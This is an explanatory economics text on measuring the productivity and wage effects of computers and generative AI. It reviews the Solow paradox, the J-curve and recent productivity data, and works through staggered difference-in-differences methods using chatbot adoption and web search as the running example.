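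Following workers over time can also give misleading results in ways that better data would not fix. Spitz-Oener points out that employers rarely cut wages, so people who stop using a computer keep their pay. If people who start using one gain 4%, those who stop lose nothing, and the two groups are the same size, the estimated average effect is 2%. The method also assumes that ability is worth the same amount throughout. If employers begin to pay more for ability just as able people get computers, those people's pay will rise for a reason unrelated to the computers. DiNardo and Pischke suggested this as a reason why British and French panels gave different results, as pay gaps between workers had been widening since the early 1980s in Britain but not in France.

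### Solow's remark

While some economists compared workers, others looked for the effects of computers in the national accounts. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*.

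The remark became known as the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. As evidence that computers did not raise productivity, it relies on a before-and-after comparison, which assumes that without computers productivity would have kept growing as it did in the decades before 1973. That assumption is weak, because the oil shocks and much else also happened after 1973.

Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, showed that the effect of computers would have been hard to see in any case. The country's stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output, so a 20% annual return would have raised annual output by 2%. Because the stock had taken about 30 years to build up, this would have added less than 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. Returns anywhere from −20% to +40% would have changed growth by only about 0.1 points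 a year, so a terrible investment and an excellent one would have looked much the same in the national figures. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, likewise began his list of explanations with computers' small share of national output and of the capital stock.

The other explanations fell into four groups, of which Brynjolfsson thought *mismeasurement* was probably the largest. Statisticians have to remove price rises from sales figures to get real output, which is difficult when quality changes. If a clothing firm uses computers to offer shirts in more colours and sizes, each shirt costs more to make, and statisticians may count the higher price as inflation instead of better choice. Cash machines let people get money at midnight, but if customers then write fewer cheques, and statisticians count cheques as a bank's output, banks will seem to produce less. Such errors explain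 a slowdown only if they got worse as computers spread. Sceptics also doubted that service quality had improved, or that more choice, such as six dozen brands of breakfast cereal, was worth much to consumers.

*Lags* were another possibility. Many executives in one survey expected information technology to take as long as five years to pay off, and a study by Brynjolfsson and others found that its strongest effects on how firms were organised took two to three years to appear. *Redistribution* means that a company may use computers to win customers from a rival, so the company gains but the country produces no more. *Mismanagement* covers firms that buy systems that don't pay off, or whose staff turn the saved effort into slack. Suh and Oh make a recent version of the slack argument, claiming that Korean workers take the time AI saves as leisure on the job.

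These explanations imply different results in data on individual firms. If computers only redistribute sales, firms that buy them should do better even though the economy does not. If managers are wasting the money, neither the firms nor the economy should do better. If there are lags, both should do better, but late.

### Electric motors

The best-known argument that productivity gains lag behind new technology came from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes it at length. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares reached 50% only in the 1920s, when electricity began to show up in productivity growth.

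Factories had run on one large steam engine or water wheel, with shafts and belts carrying power to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gain came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines to suit the work. David attributed the delay to old plants that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. It also took time to train architects and engineers to design the new ones.

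Other historians support this account. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the shift to individual motors to 1880–1930 and considers the energy saved less important than the extra output from the same labour and capital. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to factories organised around electric power.

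The comparison with electrification has a serious weakness as evidence about computers, however, because an invention that will raise productivity only after twenty years looks the same at ten years as one that never will. David showed that Solow's remark was compatible with large eventual gains, but he could not show that the gains would come. In a later paper, he defended the comparison against critics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common.

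Annual productivity growth was about one percentage point higher in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) attributed about two-thirds of that increase to information technology, counting both its use across the economy and efficiency gains in making computers.

Growth accounting estimates an input's contribution to economic growth by multiplying its share of national income by its growth rate. If computers earn 1.5% of national income and the stock of them grows by 20% a year, they contribute 0.3 points to growth. By this measure, computers contributed little until firms were buying them in very large numbers. But the method assumes that firms pay roughly what computers are worth to them. If firms had wasted half their computers, the calculated contribution would have been the same, and the waste would have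 lowered the residual, the part of growth that no measured input accounts for. Growth accounting can show that computers were a large enough input to matter, but not what output would have been without them.

### Firms that bought more computers

Data on individual firms offered a way past the problem of national averages. Economists usually analyse such data with a *production function*, a formula for how much a firm produces from its inputs. A common version is

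Q = A × K^a × H^h × L^b

where Q is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, H is computer hardware, L is labour, and A is the firm's general productivity. The exponent h gives the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more hardware and the same amount of everything else. Researchers take logarithms, which turn the formula into a sum, and then estimate the exponents by regression across many firms.

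The extra output from one more dollar of hardware is h × Q / H, where Q is yearly output, H is the value of the hardware, and h is the percentage rise in output that goes with a 1% rise in hardware. For example, if a hypothetical firm produces $1 billion a year with $20 million of computers and h is 0.016, one more dollar of computers goes with 80 cents more output every year.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1996), in *Paradox Lost?*, applied this method to 367 large American firms between 1987 and 1991 and estimated a return of 81%. The figure is gross, so part of it covers the rapid fall in a computer's value. Even so, it differed sharply from the results of the studies that Brynjolfsson had reviewed three years before. One of them, by Loveman, used data on 60 business units and found that computers added approximately nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to their newer data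 and larger sample.

Their finding is evidence against widespread mismanagement, but it does not rule out redistribution, because a firm's output includes sales taken from rivals. A more basic problem is that well-run firms may both buy more computers and produce more. This is the same selection problem as with abler workers, except that the confounding factor is the firm's general productivity, A, rather than a worker's ability.

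In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994 to test whether firms whose computer stocks grew faster also had faster productivity growth. Comparing changes within firms controlled for constant differences between them. The gain was about what a normal investment would return when measured over one year, and up to five times larger when measured over five to seven years.

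Measurement error could explain part of that growth. Suppose that errors in recording firms' computers vary as much between firms as genuine one-year growth in computers does. Half the variation in the one-year data is then noise, so the estimate is half the true effect. Over five years, genuine growth accumulates, while errors occur only in the first and last measurements. If growth in each year is independent of growth in the others, noise is only a sixth of the five-year variation, and the estimate is five-sixths of the true effect. The measured return is then two-thirds higher over five years than over one, even though the true effect is the same. For measurement error to produce a fivefold rise, the errors would have to be much larger than the genuine changes in the one-year data.

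Brynjolfsson and Hitt's explanation is that computers need other investments, which take years. A firm that installs a stock-control system also has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and change who makes which decisions. The measured long-run return to computers then includes the return to all that work, which the firm's accounts rarely list as an investment. In 1993, Brynjolfsson gave the example of Batterymarch, an investment firm that rebuilt its whole process around information technology instead of adding computers to the old one.

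So the long-run figure is the effect of computers together with reorganisation, and a firm that only bought the hardware should not expect it. The longer window also gives other causes more time to affect the result. A company with a popular new product may expand, buy computers and become more productive over seven years, and the comparison would count some of that gain as an effect of the computers.

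### The J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity figures, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. While a firm is reorganising, it uses paid hours to create procedures and skills that the statistics do not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later these raise sales, but the statistics do not count them as an input, so measured productivity rises by more than actual productivity.

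A hypothetical firm illustrates the size of the distortion. It has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. When it adopts a new technology, 10 of them stop making goods and spend two years redesigning how everyone works. From the third year, all 100 make goods again, and sales are 15% higher than before the firm adopted the technology.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
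|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Sales | $10.0m | $9.0m | $11.5m |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |

In each of the first two years, the redesign team produces new procedures worth $1 million, if we value them at what the team's time would otherwise have produced. The last row includes this amount, and the apparent loss of 10% disappears. By year three, the firm owns $2 million of new procedures. If such an asset has to earn 25% a year to cover its cost, $0.5 million of the extra sales is a return on past work. Subtracting that leaves a gain of 10% instead of the measured 15%.

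Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that including the unrecorded assets that accompany software and computer hardware would put the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, not just labour. Since nobody records these assets directly, they inferred their value from how highly stock markets valued the companies that owned the technology, so the figure depends on investors having valued those companies roughly correctly.

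The J-curve has the same weakness as David's comparison with electric motors, because a failed technology also produces an early dip. To distinguish a dip that will end from one that won't, researchers need separate evidence that firms are building something, such as records of hours spent on training and redesign. In an earlier chapter on AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that researchers should expect optimism about a technology and disappointing statistics to occur together while an economy restructures. This is reasonable, but it means disappointing statistics alone are not evidence that a technology will succeed or fail.

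### Do AI users earn more?

AI users probably earn more on average, for the same kind of reason as computer users did in the 1980s. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) notes that middle- and upper-wage office workers use AI most, and that managers in a survey by the consultancy BCG used it at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. A regression like Krueger's would therefore show a wage premium for AI use even if AI had no effect on pay. The usual controls would remove only some of this premium, because Bick and colleagues found that demographic traits barely predict who uses AI for a given task.

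One pencil test for AI would be to add video calls, spreadsheets or a second monitor to the regression and see whether they are also associated with higher pay. Past pay is an even better placebo, because ChatGPT cannot have raised anyone's wages before its release in November 2022. Danish adopters of ChatGPT were already better paid before it existed, so a simple comparison of users' and non-users' pay fails this test, at least in Denmark, as the French computer premium did. Humlum and Vestergaard followed Danish workers to December 2024 and could rule out effects on earnings and recorded hours larger than 2%.

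Small wage effects in a panel could also mean that pay adjusts slowly, as they could in the French studies. Selection into AI use may be harder to correct for than selection into computer use, because workers can open a chatbot themselves, whereas in the 1980s an employer usually bought the computer and decided who got it. AI users therefore differ from non-users in curiosity and confidence as well as in rank.

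Some other results suggest that AI affects pay. A study of more than 12,000 European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues, summarised by Imas, estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% and that workers in adopting firms earned more. The researchers matched each firm to similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption as an instrument. This removes the effect of a European firm being well run, but would not remove the effect of a boom that led a whole industry to buy AI and raise pay in both Europe and America. The data also start in 2019, so they include AI from before chatbots.

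The same study's results are similar to Brynjolfsson and Hitt's finding on reorganisation. Each extra percentage point of spending on workforce training was associated with a further 5.9 points of productivity gain from AI, and each extra point on software and data infrastructure with a further 2.4. Firms that train their staff may also be better managed in other ways, so the training may not account for all of the extra gain.

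Frank and colleagues, also in Imas's review, found that after ChatGPT's release, American graduates whose university courses overlapped more with what AI can do earned more in their first jobs and found work faster. But they also found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make ChatGPT look responsible for a trend that was already under way.

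### AI in the national figures

American productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT's release, and economists disagree about why. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the effect of AI had become visible. He put productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%, and interpreted this as the upward part of the J-curve. Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, agreed in March that AI may be contributing. Imas, who summarises both in his review, also changed his mind.

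The acceleration is milder in Furman's own figures. Productivity in the non-farm business sector grew by an average of 2.2% a year over the six years to the end of 2025, and by 2.5% a year over the last two. That implies roughly 2.05% a year over the first four, so growth has picked up by less than half a percentage point. When he compares growth from one business-cycle peak to the next, the current cycle is the second-best since 1973, but only average for the period since the Second World War.

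The size of the speedup depends heavily on the baseline, as it did for Solow. Growth in 2025 was 1.3 points above the decade's average of 1.4%, but growth over the last two years was only 0.45 points faster than in the previous four. Neither baseline is a good estimate of what growth would have been without AI, since both include the pandemic and its aftermath.

Direct estimates of AI's contribution to productivity differ widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI added about 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated in 2025 that generative AI could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Spread over nearly three years, that is a little under half a point a year, more than 40 times the Penn Wharton figure. The two groups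 measured different kinds of productivity, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

The St. Louis figure comes from workers' own reports of the time they save and shares the biases of such reports. It also assumes that people turn saved time into output. If half of the reported saving were real, and workers turned half of that into extra output, the contribution would be about 0.1 points a year. In Brynjolfsson's 1993 calculation, a contribution from computers of about that size was invisible. Even the full St. Louis figure would explain less than half of the 1.3-point acceleration in Brynjolfsson's comparison.

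Revisions to the data can be as large as the effect in dispute. Part of Brynjolfsson's case was that statisticians had revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs while output stayed strong. That is about 0.25% of all American payroll jobs, so the revision alone raises measured output per worker by about the same percentage.

Surveys of firms give little evidence that AI has had a large effect so far. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. An executive may not notice a gain of 0.5%, so these answers are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

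Large gains on single tasks can coexist with small gains nationally. Imas describes experiments with gains of 14 to 55%, but points out that a programmer who writes code faster still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. If writing code takes 30% of the working week and AI doubles its speed, the whole job speeds up by about 18%. Only some workers have jobs like that, and only some of them use AI well, so a 55% gain in an experiment can be consistent with a national gain of a fraction of a per cent.

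If the J-curve does describe AI, part of the recent upswing would be the return on hours that firms spent on training and redesign in 2023 and 2024, which the statistics counted as a cost. Attributing the whole rise to AI's effects in 2025 would overstate that year's gain and hide the earlier expense.

### Time the figures do not count

Labour productivity is the output that businesses sell divided by the hours worked to produce it, so it leaves out unpaid time. The woman who drafted her letter of complaint in 10 minutes instead of 40 gained half an hour, but measured productivity did not change. It also would not change if she spent an extra hour in the evening talking to the chatbot for fun. Output includes subscriptions and advertising, but not any further value she gets from a free answer, because the answer has no price.

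Some of these changes at home move the figures in the wrong direction, as the fall in cheque use did for banks. Someone who used to pay an accountant $150 for a tax return may now prepare it with a chatbot in an evening. National output falls by $150, and the accountant's paid hours fall too, unless another client takes up the time. Measured productivity could go up or down depending on whether the accountant earned more or less per hour than the average worker. The figures leave out the evening of unpaid work, although it is the part of the change that most affects how the person spends the day. Anthropic's survey of its users suggests that such savings are not rare.

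Time saved at work raises measured productivity only if it adds output or shortens the recorded day. When a worker finishes a report an hour early, the measure rises if they go home and the employer records the shorter day, but not if they stay until five without producing more.

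## Following adopters over time: staggered difference-in-differences

Researchers can follow people who start using AI, as Entorf and colleagues followed French workers who got computers, and see whether their searches, working hours or visits to websites change. But these may change for other reasons. If a household starts using ChatGPT in June and searches the web less in July, the reason may be the summer holidays. *Difference-in-differences* therefore subtracts the change over the same months among people who did not start using AI. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, traces the method to John Snow's analysis of a London cholera outbreak, published in 1855.

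### Two groups, two months

Suppose some households start using a chatbot at the end of June. They average 40 web searches a week in June and 30 in July. Households without a chatbot average 30 in June and 27 in July. The estimate is

(30 − 40) − (27 − 30) = −10 − (−3) = −7

so the chatbot appears to have replaced seven searches a week. The adopters searched more than the others to begin with, but this does no harm, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups.

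The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot, the adopters' searches would also have fallen by 3, to 37. Nobody can observe whether they would have. The estimate also assumes that the adopters did not change their habits in June because they were about to get a chatbot.

However, "the same change" can mean the same number of searches or the same percentage. The other households made 3 fewer searches, a 10% drop. If the adopters would also have cut their searches by 10%, they would have made 36, and the effect is −6 instead of −7. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, stress that parallel trends in the logarithm of an outcome rule out parallel trends in its level. A researcher therefore has to choose between them, and the choice matters more when the groups start far apart, as they will if heavy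 web users take up chatbots first.

### Many starting dates

Real households start in different weeks, which economists call *staggered adoption*. For decades the standard way to handle this was the two-way fixed effects regression:

Y_it = α_i + β_t + τ D_it + ε_it

Y_it is the number of searches household i makes in week t. The constant α_i is the household's usual level, and the constant β_t captures anything that affects everybody in week t, such as a holiday or an election. D_it is 0 until the household adopts the chatbot and 1 from then on, τ is the effect of adoption we want to estimate, and ε_it is everything else. With two groups and two periods, τ equals the difference-in-differences above.

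*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) found regressions of this general kind in 20% of the empirical articles that the American Economic Review published between 2010 and 2012, though fewer than a tenth of those articles had staggered adoption.

The equation has a single τ for everybody at every date. This fits chatbots poorly, since people probably take weeks or months to change their habits after adopting one.

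### How the regression gets the sign wrong

This example follows two equally large groups over three weeks. Early adopters start using AI in week 2 and late adopters in week 3. Nothing else affects their searches, so any change from before adoption is the true effect of AI.

| Change in weekly searches since week 1 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Late adopters | 0 | 0 | −2 |

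AI reduces searches in every week that anybody uses it, by an average of 4.7 across the three cases.

Between weeks 1 and 2, the early adopters start and the late adopters still have no AI. Comparing them gives the right answer for the early adopters' first week:

(−2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = −2

Between weeks 2 and 3, the late adopters start, and the only people left to compare them with are the early adopters, who already have AI:

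(−2 − 0) − (−10 − (−2)) = −2 + 8 = +6

The late adopters made 2 fewer searches, while the early adopters made 8 fewer because AI's effect on them was still growing. Subtracting the early adopters' change makes the late adopters seem to have made 6 more searches, because it removes part of AI's effect rather than the change that would have happened anyway.

The regression averages the two comparisons and estimates that AI raises searches by two a week, although AI lowered them for everyone. A sample of a million households would give the same answer, because the error doesn't come from chance. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons with people who are already treated "forbidden comparisons".

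Goodman-Bacon proved that this averaging is general. The two-way fixed effects estimate is always a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. With ten starting dates and a group that never adopts, there are 100 such comparisons, and 45 of them use people who have already adopted as the comparison group. The weights depend on the size of the groups and on when they start, and groups that start near the middle of the data get the most. Adding a few months to the end of a study can therefore change the estimate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Goodman-Bacon also showed that the estimate splits into parts:

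estimate = weighted average of true effects + differences in trends − growth in the effect among people already treated

In the example, the weighted average of true effects is −2, the difference in trends is 0, and the growth term is −4, half of the early adopters' further fall of 8. So the estimate is −2 + 0 − (−4) = +2.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reached the same problem from another direction. They proved that, under parallel trends, the expected estimate is a weighted sum of the true effects in each group and period. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. In the example the sum is

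1 × (−2) + ½ × (−2) − ½ × (−10) = +2

where the terms are the early adopters in week 2, the late adopters in week 3 and the early adopters in week 3. The negative weight arises because the regression also predicts who has AI, using the household and week constants. Early adopters have AI in two-thirds of the weeks, everybody has it in week 3, and half of all the observations involve AI. The prediction for early adopters in week 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, which is impossible for a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Their actual value of 1 is below the prediction, so the regression counts them as having less AI than expected, and their effect enters with a minus sign.

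Negative weights are most likely for groups that have had the treatment for a long time, and in periods when most people have it. Both conditions apply to early ChatGPT adopters observed in 2026.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also offer a check that uses only the estimate and the weights. Dividing the size of the estimate by the standard deviation of the weights gives the smallest standard deviation of true effects at which the true average could be zero. In the example this is about 1.1 searches a week. The actual effects (−2, −10 and −2) have a standard deviation of 3.8, so the sign of the estimate doesn't show whether the true average is positive or negative.

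If we add a third group of the same size that never adopts and whose searches never change, the regression gives −2. The sign is now right, but the early adopters' −10 gets zero weight, and the estimate is less than half the true average of −4.7.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in real studies. Abadie and colleagues accept the theory but judge, from two applications, that such concerns are "unlikely to derail" these designs in practice. Other re-analyses found larger problems. Goodman-Bacon repeated a study of American divorce laws and female suicide. The regression gave about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. Borusyak and colleagues re-estimated how much of a tax rebate households spend in the first quarter and got 8 to 11%, about half the benchmark estimates.

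These cases are compatible because the size of the error depends on how much effects change over time and how many people never get the treatment. Chatbot studies are prone to large errors because the effects of chatbots change a lot over time and few people never use one.

### Comparing only with people who haven't started

The repairs all drop the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, do this by estimating a separate effect for each starting date and each later period. They call it the group-time average treatment effect:

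ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t(g) − Y_t(0) | G = g]

Here g is the week in which a group starts, t is the week in which researchers measure the outcome, Y_t(g) is the outcome in week t after starting in week g, and Y_t(0) is the outcome without ever starting. The symbol E[… | G = g] means the average among people who started in week g. If nobody changes behaviour before adopting and trends are parallel, this equals

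E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | G = g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | D_t = 0]

Researchers take the average change from the last week before adoption to week t among people who started in week g. They then subtract the average change over the same weeks among people who still haven't started in week t.

With the never-adopters included, the example has three such effects, and all three are correct. ATT(2, 2) is −2, measured against everyone else. ATT(2, 3) is −10 − 0 = −10, and only the never-adopters can be the comparison group because the late adopters have started by then. ATT(3, 3) is −2, again measured against the never-adopters.

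Researchers then choose how to average these effects. Averaging over everyone who uses AI gives the −4.7 that the regression missed, while averaging by time since adoption gives −2 in the first week of use and −10 in the second. Averages by time since adoption can mislead, however, because different people contribute to each one. Suppose people who started in 2024 make 10 fewer searches a week from the first day, people who started in 2026 make 2 fewer, and neither effect ever changes. If the groups are equally large, the average effect is −6 in the first month of use and −10 after two years, so it seems to grow, but only because the 2024 group alone has used the tool for that long. Callaway and Sant'Anna discuss averaging only over groups observed for the full length of use being compared, which avoids this problem but leaves out the most recent adopters.

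They also let researchers choose the comparison group. People who never adopt are available every week, but they may be quite unlike adopters. People who will adopt later are probably more similar, but their number shrinks each month.

Parallel trends may be more plausible among people of the same age or with similar earlier browsing, and the method allows such controls if they date from before adoption. Controls measured afterwards can bias the estimate. If a chatbot adds 10 minutes to someone's time online, comparing adopters with non-adopters who now spend the same time online removes part of the effect. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) extends the group-time approach to controls that the treatment itself may change. Like Callaway and Sant'Anna, it drops anyone who adopted by the first period, because no earlier data exist for them. A browsing panel that begins in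 January 2024 would therefore lose everyone who took up ChatGPT in the 13 months after its release, who are probably some of its keenest users.

### Effects week by week

Many researchers replace the single τ with a separate coefficient for each period before and after adoption. This method, called an *event study*, can show patterns that an average hides. Abadie and colleagues studied laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, which American states adopted at different dates. A single coefficient gave a small, statistically insignificant fall of 0.22 divorces per 1,000 people. The event study showed a rise of about 0.3 in the first seven years, then a fall to about 0.4 below what the rate would otherwise have been, perhaps because the laws first let a backlog of unhappy couples divorce.

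Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found a similar problem in event-study regressions. If groups that start at different dates respond differently, the coefficient for, say, the third week can include effects from other weeks. Coefficients for the weeks before adoption can also include effects from after it, so the regression can show a pre-adoption trend that didn't exist.

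Their solution, usually called Sun and Abraham after the published version, estimates a separate effect for each group at each distance from its starting date, then averages across groups, weighted by size. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) shows that each of these effects is the difference between the average change in one group and the average change among people who never start. Without extra controls, the results match versions of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Abraham and Sun applied their estimator to 2,813 older Americans who went into hospital and found that hospital stays raised what patients spent on medical care and cut what they earned. The usual regression gave the opposite sign for both effects.

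Borusyak and colleagues instead fill in the missing outcomes directly:

1. Fit the household and week constants using only observations from households that don't yet have AI.
2. Use them to predict what each adopter would have done in each week after adoption, and subtract the prediction from what the adopter actually did.
3. Average the differences with whatever weights answer the question.

For example, suppose a household made 40 searches in week 1, and searches by households without AI fell by 3 between week 1 and week 3. The prediction for week 3 is 37. If the household made 27, its estimated effect is −10.

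Because this method uses every week before adoption, it can be much more precise. In the tax-rebate data, the margins of error were about 50% wider with de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator, and 2 to 3.5 times as wide with Abraham and Sun's. But parallel trends must hold over all those weeks. A browsing panel that goes back to 2020 includes the pandemic, when future adopters who worked from home may have changed their habits differently from everyone else. Callaway and Sant'Anna's version with never-adopters needs parallel trends only from adoption onwards, so it may be the better choice despite its wider margins of error.

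### Adoption that follows a change in needs

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) treats variation in adoption timing and violations of parallel trends as separate problems. The corrected estimators solve only the timing problem, and for AI, violations of parallel trends are probably more serious.

Suppose a student starts a dissertation in October and opens a chatbot account the same week. Her searches rise from 30 a week to 35, but without the chatbot they would have risen to 45. AI has replaced 10 searches a week, but if the comparison group's searches stay flat, every estimator in this section gives an effect of +5 for people like her.

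The error can also go the other way. A man planning a long trip makes 60 searches a week for two weeks, gets tired of it and tries a chatbot. Once he has booked the trip, his searches return to their usual 30. A comparison with the week before adoption shows a drop of 30 searches a week, even if the chatbot replaced none of them. Economists call a similar pattern in job training *Ashenfelter's dip*. People enrol after their earnings fall, and some of the later recovery would have happened anyway. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille state that their assumptions rule out Ashenfelter's dip.

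Callaway and Sant'Anna allow behaviour to change for a known number of weeks before adoption by moving the baseline back to before the change. For the traveller, a baseline two months earlier would give the right answer. An earlier baseline doesn't help with the student, whose dissertation began when she adopted the chatbot and continued afterwards. Using only later adopters as the comparison group doesn't help much either, because someone who will start a dissertation next year may resemble her in every other way but isn't writing one now.

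### Testing for earlier trends

Researchers usually defend parallel trends by checking whether adopters and the comparison group moved together before adoption. This check is worth doing, but it is weak. In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth took 12 papers from leading economics journals and simulated what would happen if their groups had been drifting apart at a steady rate all along. He chose rates of drift that the usual test would catch only half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

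For example, suppose the estimates for one period before adoption and one period after each have a standard error of 1 search a week. AI has no effect, but adopters' weekly searches are falling by an extra 2 each period for other reasons. The test on the earlier period will miss this drift about half the time. The same drift will produce a statistically significant "effect" of AI in the later period about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

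In most of Roth's cases, the bias was larger among simulated datasets that passed the test than among all of them, because chance errors that hid the drift before adoption tended to add to it afterwards. He notes that published papers may be a biased sample, since journals probably prefer studies that pass. Borusyak and colleagues propose a test that uses only observations from before adoption, and show that passing it does not add this bias if the errors are independent and equally variable. Household browsing is unlikely to meet that condition exactly, because one busy week tends to follow another.

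More data from before adoption would help detect a steady drift, but not a sudden change at the time of adoption. Roth makes this point about Covid-19 cases, for which trends from before 2019 would be of very little use. Similarly, two years of parallel browsing trends are no evidence that browsing would have stayed parallel without ChatGPT in the week someone loses a job and starts using it.

Rambachan and Roth (2023) proposed a partial answer, which is to calculate how far parallel trends would have to fail to overturn a result. One version assumes that departures from parallel trends after adoption are no larger than some multiple of the largest departure before it. Suppose that, before adoption, the gap between adopters and the comparison group never moved by more than 0.5 searches from one week to the next, and that the estimated effect eight weeks after adoption is −6 searches. If the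 gap could have kept moving by 0.5 a week, it could have moved by up to 4 searches in that time, so the true effect lies between −10 and −2, before allowing for sampling error. At 1.5 times the earlier maximum, the range is −12 to 0. The finding that AI reduced searches therefore holds unless departures after adoption were at least 1.5 times as large as the largest one before it.

This is more informative than a pass-or-fail test, because readers can judge whether 1.5 is a lot. But it still uses the earlier weeks as a guide to the later ones. The student's dissertation raised her searches by 15 in one week, which is 30 times the largest earlier movement in this example and more than any multiple a researcher would normally consider.

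### Running out of non-adopters

All these methods need a comparison group of people who haven't started using AI yet, and that group shrinks each month. Most American adults under 65 already use generative AI. People who still avoid it after years of publicity are increasingly unlike those who use it, and many of them see AI Overviews in their search results anyway. These problems matter more than the loss of precision, which is minor in a large panel because even the last 10% of 10,000 households would be 1,000.

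If everyone eventually adopts, some effects can't be estimated. Borusyak and colleagues prove that assuming parallel trends is then not enough to estimate the effect at any length of use equal to or longer than the gap between the first and last starting dates. In the original example, where the groups start one week apart, neither the early adopters' −10 nor the late adopters' −2 can be estimated, because nobody is without AI in week 3. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator leaves both blank, which is less misleading than reporting +2 but leaves researchers with one week of data out of three.

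For AI, this means that evidence will be missing first for the newest models, because estimating the effect of late-2026 chatbots requires a comparison group of people who still weren't using any chatbot then.

### What counts as adopting

The methods treat adoption as permanent, and researchers have to decide when it starts. In browsing data, the start could be the first visit to a chatbot, the third visit in a month or the first month with visits every week, and the choice can affect the estimates.

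If adoption is defined by the first visit, people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned count as adopters. If regular users make 8 fewer searches a week, and the 40% of first-time visitors who never come back don't change how much they search, the average effect is 4.8 fewer searches a week. This correctly estimates the effect of starting to use ChatGPT, much like an intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate, but not the effect of continuing to use it.

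A stricter rule has the opposite problem, because it treats early use as non-use. Suppose someone's weekly searches fall by 2 during a month of occasional visits, and by 8 in total once they become a regular user. If adoption dates from the start of regular use, the baseline already includes the fall of 2, so the estimate is −6 instead of −8. The recorded adoption date is also too late for anyone who used the phone app for months before opening ChatGPT on a home computer.

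Strict adoption rules can also create a false effect. Requiring five visits in a week selects weeks when people had an unusual amount to look up and probably also searched more than usual. The following weeks are calmer on average, so searches fall after "adoption" even if the chatbot replaced none of them. A study should therefore report results under several rules. If the estimate grows sharply as the rule gets stricter, part of the growth may come from the rule.

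### A tool that keeps improving

Difference-in-differences was designed for treatments like divorce laws, which stay roughly the same after states adopt them, but chatbots change after people start using them. ChatGPT has gained web search since December 2022, which makes it a much closer substitute for a search engine. Someone who started using it in 2023 therefore received a different treatment from someone who started in 2026, and the 2023 adopter's treatment has kept changing since.

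This makes the failure of two-way fixed effects worse. When a better model appears, everyone who already uses the chatbot may cut their searches again, and the regression uses them as a comparison group for people who are just starting. Event-study regressions that assume the same effect for everyone at a given length of use also fail. Suppose we have the original two groups without any never-adopters, but a better model comes out in week 3, so the late adopters make 6 fewer searches in their first week instead of 2. A regression with one coefficient for the first week of use and one for the second now estimates −6 for the second week, although the early adopters' true effect is −10. The estimate is wrong because the regression assumes that the first week of use had the same effect on both groups.

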